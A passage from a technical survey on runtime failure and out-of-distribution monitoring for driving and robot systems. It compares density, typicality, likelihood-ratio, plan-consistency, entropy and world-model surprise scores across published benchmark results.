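because squaring crowds the small values together and spreads out the large ones. A reading of x = 0.1 becomes y = 0.01, with a density of 5. A reading of x = 0.9 becomes y = 0.81, with a density of 0.56. An alarm for the 5% of readings with the lowest density would now sound for the brightest ones, where x is above 0.95. If the camera stored the square root of x, the same rule would flag the darkest readings, below 0.05. The scenes have not changed, and each stored value can be converted back to x without loss.

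Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a reversible change in how one records an image should not change whether the image counts as an anomaly. Density breaks this principle as badly as possible. Choose almost any set of scores s(x), as long as they vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Then replace the last coordinate of x with

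∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

where D is the number of coordinates. This stretches space by p/s at each point, and dividing the old density p by the stretch leaves exactly s. A reversible change of coordinates can therefore give the anomalies the highest density and normal images the lowest. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh also prove that one can swap the densities of any normal point and any anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the codes follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to identify the anomalies.

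Le Lan and Dinh accept that deliberate tampering to defeat an alarm is rare. But they point out that the sensor, exposure software and resizing all transform an image before it reaches the model, and nobody chose those steps to make density meaningful. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every representation, though density may still work well in a carefully chosen one.

Other researchers attribute the problem to imperfect models. If photographs and images of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give every house number a density of zero, and the alarm would sound each time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor model fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions are fully separate, because even slight random noise in the pixels makes them overlap. Engineers have to work with imperfect models in any case,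 so both explanations imply in practice that a low-density alarm needs some correction.

### Three ways to correct the score

A typicality test sounds the alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low:

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images, and ε is the tolerance. In the 1,000-dimensional example, −log p(x) at the centre would differ from H by 500 nats and set off the alarm. The test fails when unfamiliar images have about the same density as normal ones, because it measures only density.

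Likelihood ratios compare two models. The monitor computes

log p(x) − log b(x)

and warns when the result is low. The second density, b, comes from a background model that captures what images are like in general. Researchers have trained background models on altered versions of the normal images or on millions of unrelated pictures. If both models find a smooth grey sky easy to predict, the sky adds about the same amount to both densities and cancels out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the new images cancels too, on average. The ratio also answers the objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But engineers have to choose the background model, and in doing so they guess what anomalies will look like.

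The input-complexity correction, which Serrà and colleagues proposed, uses an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size in bits of the image as a compressed file, such as a PNG. The first term is roughly the number of bits the learned model would need to compress the same image. A high score means the learned model has little or no advantage over the general-purpose compressor, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per pixel value with the model and 5.5 as a PNG, and a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6 (the PNG sizes are invented). The photograph scores −2.0 and the house number −1.2, so the house number now appears less familiar than the photograph. The correction requires a suitable compressor, which may not exist for lidar or other unusual data.

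*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared these corrections on the same flow. The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Each heading in the table lists the collection used for training first and the collection of unfamiliar images second. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

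| Warning score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |

All three corrections fix the house-number case, where plain density ranked the images in the wrong order 97% of the time. But they can do badly in cases that plain density handled well. On digits and clothing, the likelihood ratio scored 0.087, while plain density scored 0.979. A designer who does not know in advance what kind of unfamiliar scene will appear cannot tell from these results which correction to use.

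### Flows and diffusion models in 2026

Kim and Yoon found a method that works on all four pairs, but most of its success comes from measuring image similarity rather than density. They compare a new image with the training images, using features from a separate network trained on a large general image collection. They then add random noise to the image, with more noise the less it resembles anything in the training set, and measure the density of the result. The noise raises entropy and so removes the advantage of simple images. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992. However, the similarity measurement alone scored 0.995, without any density model. Discarding the image and scoring only noise, again with stronger noise for less similar images, gave 0.994. In a further test with an artificially weakened similarity signal, the density model raised the AUROC from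 0.76 to 0.82, but plain density already scored 0.997 on that pair.

A flow's codes contain information that their density doesn't capture. Suppose a code of 1,000 numbers alternates between 1 and −1. Its distance from the centre is √1000, so its density is typical, but it is clearly not random noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test for such patterns in two ways. They check whether the numbers in the code follow a bell curve, and whether the strength of the code's frequencies varies as much as it should for random noise. They compare each result with those for normal images and use the more extreme of the two as the warning score. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images, and it consistently did better than typicality and plain density in tests on several pairs of image collections.

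High scores on these collections can reflect trivial differences between the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that scored 0.999 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CelebA faces when its designers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, which made them blurry. When the designers shrank the higher-resolution images instead, the score dropped to 0.502. A driving monitor's test score could be misleading in the same way if the familiar and unfamiliar images came from different cameras.

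Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have density problems of their own. Researchers train a network to recover a clean image x from a noisy version, x_t = αx + βε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α and β set the mixture. The best estimate of the clean image, on average, is

(x_t + β² · ∇log p_t(x_t)) / α

where p_t is the density of noisy images and ∇log p_t points in the direction in which log density rises fastest. The network thus learns the slope of the density, and calculating the density itself takes many further steps.

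*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on 12 pairs of image collections. Density from a diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.584, only slightly better than chance. A method based on how well the model restored noisy images averaged 0.817, although such models can also restore simple unfamiliar images very well. DUO combines the restoration error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to nudging the noisy image in 32 random directions. This raised the average to 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method.

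However, DUO scored 1.000 on all three pairs where the model had learned faces, but only 0.544 when it had learned CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar images were faces. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, while the best earlier method took 9.48 seconds. With that hardware, a car receiving ten frames a second could use DUO to check only about one in three.

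The paradox also appears outside images. Cao and colleagues found that flows for speech synthesis can give high density to mispronounced sounds.

### Measuring density in features instead of pixels

If pixels are a poor representation for density, engineers can choose a better one. A vision foundation model turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, that capture much of its content. *MaRS*, discussed earlier, scored reconstruction errors in such features, but a monitor can also fit a density to the features directly. The simplest choice is a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ:

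log p(f) = −½ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) + constant

where f is the feature vector. The product after the −½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training image. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this distance, computed on features from the foundation model DINOv3, reached an average AUROC of 0.990 over nine pairs of image collections. It required running the network only once per image, while one diffusion method needed about 10,000 runs and averaged 0.868.

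Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to road scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. Their familiar images came from Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. Their unfamiliar images included some with artificial fog, rain or lens flare, and others with real obstacles on the road or objects inserted by an image generator. For real fog, night, rain and snow, they used another collection, ACDC. They added its clear-weather images to the familiar data so that the monitor could not succeed just by recognising which collection an image came from.

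The researchers took features from four families of foundation model and fitted several kinds of density, including normalising flows and Gaussian mixtures. A mixture adds up several bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = Σ_k π_k · N(f | μ_k, Σ_k)

where cluster k has weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. To compare the monitors, the researchers set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and then measured what share of the unfamiliar images also passed without an alarm. These are the miss rates in the table. Grounding DINO is a foundation model for finding objects from text descriptions, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels.

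| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO, flow | Grounding DINO, mixture | DINOv2, flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 79% | 88% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 17% | 70% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 26% | 80% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Real fog | 8% | 16% | 59% |
| Real night | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| Real rain | 35% | 60% | 67% |
| Real snow | 4% | 24% | 38% |
| Real obstacles | 16% | 32% | 54% |
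| Inserted objects | 2% | 58% | 63% |

With the best combination, low density usually indicated an unfamiliar scene, including in dense fog. The monitor flagged every image with artificial rain, which put drops on the camera lens, but missed about a third of the images with real rain, which affected only the surroundings.

Foundation models did not always perform better. In a comparison between networks of the same design, a flow on features from the foundation model CLIP missed 53% of the images with dense fog, while a flow on features from a network trained on ImageNet, an older labelled image collection, missed 25%. GradNorm, which uses gradients inside the working network, missed 6% of the dense-fog images but 94% of the images with inserted objects.

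The best figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Keser and colleagues tested many versions of each foundation model and reported the two with the lowest miss rates. An engineer would have to choose a version before knowing what the car would encounter. The threshold is also too sensitive for a driver's alarm, because at ten frames a second it would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average without further filtering.

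The researchers also checked whether networks performed worse on low-density images. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label each part of a street scene, tested them on images from Indian roads, and ranked those images by density. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter with the highest density.

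## Can the quality of generated samples warn of failure?

Reconstruction error and density are both computed from the learned model's inputs. When the model that acts is generative, a monitor can also check its outputs. Many recent robots use a generative policy, a network that randomly samples a movement plan based on camera images and the robot's current position. Some systems also contain a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. Plans that contradict one another, or predictions that turn out to be wrong, may warn of a failure that a monitor could not detect from the inputs alone.

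### Why a robot's plans vary

A diffusion policy generates a plan, or sequence of movements, by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the current observation. A flow-matching policy turns noise into a plan by following a learned velocity field. Different noise can produce a different plan, which is useful because people demonstrate tasks in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrators steer a robot arm left around an obstacle and half steer it right. A generative policy can sample either route, whereas a policy that learned the average route would hit the obstacle.

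Each plan covers a fixed number of time steps, often 16. The robot carries out the first part, perhaps eight steps, then takes a new observation and samples a new plan. Two correct plans can differ greatly, so comparing one plan with another reveals little. A monitor therefore has to draw a batch of plans, as many as 256 in some tests, and compare their distributions.

### Disagreement between successive plans

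If each plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight, the second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one concern the same moments. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, proposed comparing these overlapping halves. Their score, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), adds up the disagreements since the start of the run:

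η = D(P₀, Q₁) + D(P₁, Q₂) + … + D(Pₙ₋₁, Qₙ)

Here P₀ is the batch of plans sampled at the first planning moment and Q₁ is the batch sampled at the next, both cut down to the steps they share. D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ are old plans, y and y′ are new plans, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical plans down to 0 for very different ones.

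Suppose a plan consists of one number, −1 for passing an obstacle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, and k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The squared discrepancy is 0 if all the old and new plans go left, but 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135, or 1.73, if all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right. A robot that keeps switching between the two routes therefore builds up a high score. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold that about 95% of successful runs never reach.

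*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without a false alarm. In another simulated task, two mobile robots closed a box, which was sometimes of an unfamiliar size. STAC caught 99% of the failures and gave no false alarm in 94% of the successes. A monitor that measured how far the policy's image features were from those in successful runs gave a false alarm in every success with a box of unfamiliar size.

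In a test where a real robot had to push a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. The alarm came 9.8 seconds into the run on average. Agia evaluated the detector without sending its alarms to a person.

STAC can react to a sensible decision. In the obstacle example, if half of the old plans go left and half go right, but all the new ones go left, the squared discrepancy is 0.43 although nothing is wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) later found that STAC struggled on tasks with many such choices.

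The running total causes another problem, because failed runs usually last longer than successful ones. Suppose the total rises by 1 at every step of every run, and successful runs end by step 160. A threshold of 160 will then catch every failed run that lasts until step 400, but only because the robot has taken too long. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over recent steps and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

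*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same delay when a simulated robot had to place a square nut on a peg. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. A threshold that varied during the run reduced the average detection time to 119 steps. Agia and colleagues had described STAC's computation as negligible, but Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that sampling and comparing 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per time step on a workstation graphics processor.

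### FAIL-Detect learns from successful runs

Xu and colleagues wanted a faster monitor that needed no examples of failure, which are hard to collect because even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. When a robot places a nut on a peg, for example, the nut could slip out of the gripper early or late, land on the peg at an angle, or stay on the table. Their method, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each time step and compares it with a threshold that varies over the run. They learn the score from successful demonstrations and set the threshold from successful runs of the policy.

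They compared nine scores, some based on the observation, some on the sampled plans and some on both. The most consistent was logpZO, which uses only the observation. A flow-matching network learns to carry observations from successful demonstrations to Gaussian noise. For a new observation O, the monitor estimates the corresponding noise Z in a single step and measures its squared length:

Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖²

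Here f(O) is the velocity that the network gives at O. Familiar observations should lead to noise vectors of ordinary length, and unfamiliar ones to longer vectors. The score is related to density but omits the stretch term, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, 36 times faster than STAC on the nut task.

The simulated tasks were placing the nut, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. For each task, Xu and colleagues tested the monitors on 1,000 ordinary runs of a flow-matching policy and 2,000 runs in which the camera rose by 10 centimetres partway through. They added 1,500 runs with diffusion policies to these 12,000. In the real-robot tests, two arms folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill, with 20 to 50 runs per condition. The changes included a person pulling the towel out of place, a crumpled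 towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel instead of a white or grey one.

The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use whichever score did best in each case, so a designer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. In simulation, logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight cases, and the best detection times were on average shorter than a successful run. In the examples the researchers examined, alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as the nut slipping or a fold going wrong, which is too late to prevent the mishap but can prevent further damage.

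In the tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues set thresholds from ordinary runs and then changed the conditions. Several monitors then flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. They too scored the detectors without alerting anyone.

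### Spread among plans for one observation

A monitor can also look for uncertainty in the plans sampled at a single moment, but variance is a poor measure of it. If half of the plans pass to one side of an obstacle, at −1, and half to the other, at +1, the variance is 1, even though both routes are clear. If the plans are instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, the variance is only about a third, even though many of them would hit the obstacle.

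Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. Their monitor samples a batch of plans, divides the space in front of the robot into cells, and counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each cell at a given future step. The entropy for that step is

E = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of plans in cell c. Two equally popular routes give an entropy of 1 bit, while plans spread evenly over eight cells give 3 bits. The monitor adds up the entropies for all the steps in the plan, then sums the result over recent planning moments.

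Their full system, FIPER, combines this with a test for unfamiliar observations. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The second network should match the first closely on familiar observations and poorly on others, so the difference between their outputs is used as a measure of unfamiliarity. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the entropy and the unfamiliarity exceed their thresholds. This is meant to prevent alarms for unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle and for brief rises in entropy in familiar ones.

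The test covered 1,540 runs on five tasks. In simulation, one policy had a robot arm sort blocks in 400 runs, another had it stack blocks in 800, and a third pushed the T-shaped block in 300. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape in 20 runs and pushed the chair in another 20. The researchers caused failures by changing the sizes or positions of objects. They sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. In those runs, the first images looked normal, and the trouble appeared only when the rope sprang back after the robot had laid down one end.

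The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is measured from the start of the run as a share of the maximum allowed run length, and it covers only failures that the monitor caught.

| Monitor | What it judges | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Change between successive plans | 52% | 83% | 42% |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar observations | 55% | 84% | 35% |
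| Random-network score | Unfamiliar observations | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| Entropy | Spread of plans | 92% | 56% | 25% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and spread of plans | 92% | 65% | 30% |

FIPER caught far more failures than STAC or logpZO but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Results varied by task. It caught every failure with the chair and 98% with the T-shaped block, but it flagged only 7% of successes with the chair and 56% with the block. The averages give each real task, which had 20 runs, as much weight as stacking, which had 800. When tasks are weighted by their number of runs, FIPER caught roughly 86% of failures and flagged about 42% of successes.

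The threshold matters as much as the score. With a conformal threshold, which limits the rate of false alarms under familiar conditions, one version of FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successes. Its alarms came later, at 47% of the longest run. In the table, the figures for FIPER and the entropy score use a more sensitive threshold without this limit, while those for the other three monitors use a conformal threshold. Römer and colleagues also chose the best threshold type and averaging window for each monitor from the same tests, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They scored the monitors on recorded runs, and no operator received an alarm. Because they measured time from the start of the run, the results do not show how much lead time an operator would have had.

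### When the world model's prediction fails

A world model allows a different check, because the monitor can wait a moment and compare the prediction with what happened. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, did this in the driving simulator CARLA. Their world model represents each situation with a compact code z. Before the new sensor data x arrives, it predicts a distribution over codes from the history h. Once the data arrives, it computes a second distribution that takes the data into account. Surprise is the KL divergence between the two:

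surprise = KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h))

Suppose the code has two possible values, "clear road" and "blocked road". If the model gives a clear road a 90% chance both before and after the new image, the surprise is 0. If the chance falls from 90% to 10%, the surprise is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats.

In the simulations, surprise grew as the researchers added noise to the sensors. The program then searched for a combination of sensors that gave low surprise and ignored the rest. This kept the car driving well in several tests with glare, blocked views or delayed images, although at least one sensor always remained sound. The program handled the problem without alerting a person. Surprise would also be an ambiguous warning signal, because a pedestrian stepping into the road could raise it as much as a faulty camera.

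*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective monitor for surgical robots, called FoMo-FD. Its world model learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change over four time steps, given the four preceding views and the policy's commanded movements. The monitor then runs the flow backwards from the view that actually followed to find the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared length of this noise, as in logpZO, but it measures whether the view is an unusual result of those movements rather than whether the view is unusual in itself.

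The researchers tested it on four tasks. In two, a simulated robot picked up a needle or placed a ring over a post. In the other two, a real surgical research robot pulled back synthetic tissue or inserted a small tube called a shunt. They used 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. The table compares several scores. For each task, the threshold for each score was its highest value in 19 other successful runs.

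| What the monitor scores | Failures caught, wrist camera | False alarms, wrist camera | Failures caught, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result, given history and movements (FoMo-FD) | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% |
| Observed result, given history only | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% |
| Unfamiliar observations (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% |
| Error of a single prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% |
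| Spread of 16 predictions | 4.1% | 0% | 1.6% |

The simple gap between prediction and outcome did badly, although it came from the same world model as the best score. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harmless variation. If tissue can settle in either of two positions and the model predicts only one, the error will be large in many successful runs. The warning threshold then has to be so high that real failures stay below it. The spread of predictions has a different flaw. It measures how uncertain the forecast was but doesn't account for what happened next.

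FoMo-FD's advantage over logpZO was clearest when each image looked normal but the sequence did not. When the researchers froze the camera so that the monitor kept receiving old frames, FoMo-FD caught nine of ten failures with the wrist camera, and logpZO caught one. The researchers acknowledge that a much simpler check could detect a frozen camera. But FoMo-FD also caught all 20 runs in which the robot drifted sideways while holding the ring, and logpZO caught none.

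FoMo-FD caught most failures with the wrist camera but fewer than half with the fixed camera, which was farther from the instrument tip, where most failures begin. The researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself.

In a replay of the failures that the wrist monitor had caught, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place. The monitor therefore detected these failures after they began rather than warning of them in advance. The evaluation used only recorded runs, and no surgeon received an alarm.

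### Consistent samples of the wrong action

A policy can produce the same wrong plan every time, so agreement among samples does not show that the plan is right. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and all 256 sampled plans put it on the floor beside the shelf. The next 256 plans do the same, so STAC finds no disagreement. All the plans fall in the same cells, so their entropy is zero. FIPER requires high entropy for an alarm, so it would not raise one even if the scene looked unfamiliar.

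In Agia's simulated tests, designed mainly to produce consistent failures such as stalling or drifting away from the task, STAC caught only 44% of failures. The proposed remedy adds a second monitor, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It reasons in writing about the robot's progress and then classifies the run as fine or failing. The combined system, called Sentinel, caught 93% of the failures in these tests, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. With the real chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

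The model GPT-4o needed video to tell failures from successes in the box-closing test. When it received only a single image, it classified every run as a failure. With video, it raised no alarm in 91% of the successful runs and caught 77% of the failures, but it was slow. With familiar boxes, its alarms came 21 seconds into the run on average, compared with 7 seconds for STAC. Each answer took 14 seconds on average in 2024, when the program sent its questions to GPT-4o over the internet.

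Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because erratic movements need a quick response but lack of progress does not. The argument works for a robot that puts a cup in the wrong place, but it applies poorly to driving. A confident policy can also steer a car smoothly and consistently into the wrong lane, and at 30 miles an hour the car would travel nearly 190 metres in 14 seconds.

In the surgical test, Huang and colleagues also gave a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one video frame per second and descriptions of the task and its possible failures. With the wrist camera, it caught only 18% of the failures and raised false alarms in 16% of the successes. FoMo-FD needs no such descriptions, but it can also miss consistent mistakes. Its wrist monitor was weakest on position errors, such as holding the ring out of line with the post, and caught 82% of them. If the recent views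 are already abnormal, the next view may look like a normal continuation.

A person watching the robot can notice a confident mistake without any of these scores. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had an operator with a virtual-reality controller watch a robot run by a diffusion policy. When the robot seemed likely to fail, the operator pressed a trigger to take over, corrected the movement, and released the trigger to return control to the policy. They then retrained the policy on these corrections. With 20 full demonstrations and 20 corrections, the robot put a pen in a box in nine or ten out of ten attempts, depending on the camera, compared with four or six after 40 full demonstrations and no corrections.

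The operator decided when to intervene by watching, without an alarm. Moletta and colleagues also analysed the Mahalanobis distance between new observations and the training data as a possible signal for takeover, but did not use it to alert the operator.

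## Is an unfamiliar scene a dangerous one?

Most of the scores described so far measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a driver needs to know whether something bad is about to happen. The table gives an example of each combination of familiarity and danger for a car that learned to drive in clear weather in one city.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An empty street in sunshine | A child stepping out between parked cars |
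| **Unfamiliar** | A building painted bright purple | Thick fog that hides the lane markings |

A monitor for unfamiliar scenes should correctly stay silent on the empty street and sound an alarm in the fog. But it would also sound a false alarm at the purple building and miss the danger when the child stepped out.

### Errors on familiar images

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some of a model's errors, because models also make errors on familiar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), using networks that classify small images. For two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, they simulated a perfect detector by flagging every unfamiliar image and passing every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, the detector typically missed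 more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones. These shares depend on how many familiar and unfamiliar images the test contains.

The same detector also rejects correct answers. In one example, a network classified 94% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80% at double the brightness. An alarm for every photograph at double brightness would be wrong four times out of five. At four times the brightness, the network got only 38% right, so the same alarm would usually be justified. There is no specific brightness at which a photograph becomes out-of-distribution.

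Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts this standard. The standard also affects how engineers should build monitors, because a network can misclassify its own training images. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000. When the researchers left such images out of a monitor's examples of normal data, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

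### Does the unfamiliar part matter to the task?

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* that a monitor should react only to unfamiliar features that matter to the task, which in their case was keeping a small robot car from hitting things indoors. They give the example of a robot that learned to drive in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Every image is now unfamiliar, but the colour of the ceiling doesn't affect where the robot can go.

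They trained a variational autoencoder on familiar camera images. They also trained a network to predict from an image and a planned series of steering movements whether the car would collide. To measure this network's uncertainty, they used several versions of it with different weights, all of which fitted the training data. When a new image arrives, the method has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the new image, x*, into a distribution over codes, z.
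2. The program samples codes from this distribution and decodes each one into an image, x. The decoder has only learned to produce training images, so the results look like familiar scenes.
3. The collision predictor examines the decoded images, using different weights, w.
4. The program calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the predicted times to collision, and asks a person for help if μ − βσ is less than 2 seconds.

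Mathematically, the program estimates

p(y | x*, A) = ∫∫∫ p(y | x, A, w) · p(w | D) · p(x | z) · p(z | x*) dw dx dz

where y is whether the car collides, A is the planned series of movements and D is the training data. The program approximates the integral with 100 random samples. The designer chooses β, and a higher value makes the car ask for help more often.

Suppose that β is 2. In the building with black ceilings, the decoded images might show ceilings of several colours but the same walls and doors. The predicted times to collision would then be similar, perhaps with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean gives 4 seconds, so the car drives on. When the car meets its first traffic cone, some decoded images might show a box and others an empty floor. If the mean is still 5 seconds but the standard deviation is 2, the result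 is 1 second, and the car asks for help.

Sampling several images matters because a single best guess could be disastrous. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a foreign stop sign for a familiar sign that means go. With several samples, the car might detect that the sign could mean stop or go.

A test on a real radio-controlled car used 53,018 short movements in one building for training and 29,138 in another for testing. The table shows the percentage of crashes each method averted when it let the car drive itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. "Projection" means first turning the new image into familiar-looking ones.

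| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One collision predictor, with projection | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of predictors | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble of predictors, with projection | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

A car that asked for help at random half of the time would avert about half of the crashes, but the density score alone averted only 24%. One possible reason is that a car about to hit a wall sees little except the wall, and simple images tend to have high density.

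Most of the improvement over density came from predicting collisions; projection added much less. Across four kinds of predictor, projection raised the share of crashes averted by 2 to 7 percentage points when the car drove itself half of the time. When the car drove itself 90% of the time, the effect ranged from a 0.1-point gain to a 1.2-point loss. Projection therefore helped least under the conditions in which a practical system would operate, since a car that needs help half of the time is not very useful.

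The researchers also assumed that every request for help would prevent a crash, and they calculated the results from recorded movements. They acknowledge that the encoder could behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. For example, it might turn an unfamiliar obstacle into empty floor in every sample, so nothing would trigger a request for help. In a simulated example with traffic cones, however, the uncertainty rose when a cone came into view.

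### Later task-aware monitors

Later researchers also tried to connect uncertainty to the task, but used other methods. FIPER, the robot monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's plans vary. *CARPAL*, from the Toyota Research Institute, predicts where a human driver is about to go and estimates how useful that prediction is for a later driving decision. For example, if a driver might pass a puddle on either side and both sides are clear, uncertainty about which side the driver will choose should not affect whether the car intervenes.

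A monitor can also ignore how the scene looks and check whether the model's predictions come true. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies this to networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. Moments after each prediction, the car can measure how far the predicted path was from the one the vehicle took.

A single large error is weak evidence of a problem. In three collections of real driving data, Guo and Su found that errors alternate between a low level in routine traffic and a high level in complicated traffic, even under familiar conditions. Their monitor therefore collects the errors in blocks. It measures how far the pattern in each block is from the pattern in the training data, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which STAC applies to robot plans. It then updates a running total, W:

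W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

Here D is the discrepancy for the latest block and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold b. If ζ is 0.2 and b is 1, blocks with a discrepancy of 0.1 keep W at zero. If the discrepancy rises to 0.5, each block adds 0.3 to W, and the alarm sounds at the fourth block. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays correct ones.

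This monitor needs no examples of failure, and a purple building would not trigger it unless the building affected the predictions. However, it cannot react until some predictions have turned out wrong. If a child suddenly ran into the road, the danger could be over before the total reached the threshold.

### BATON: learning from recorded takeovers

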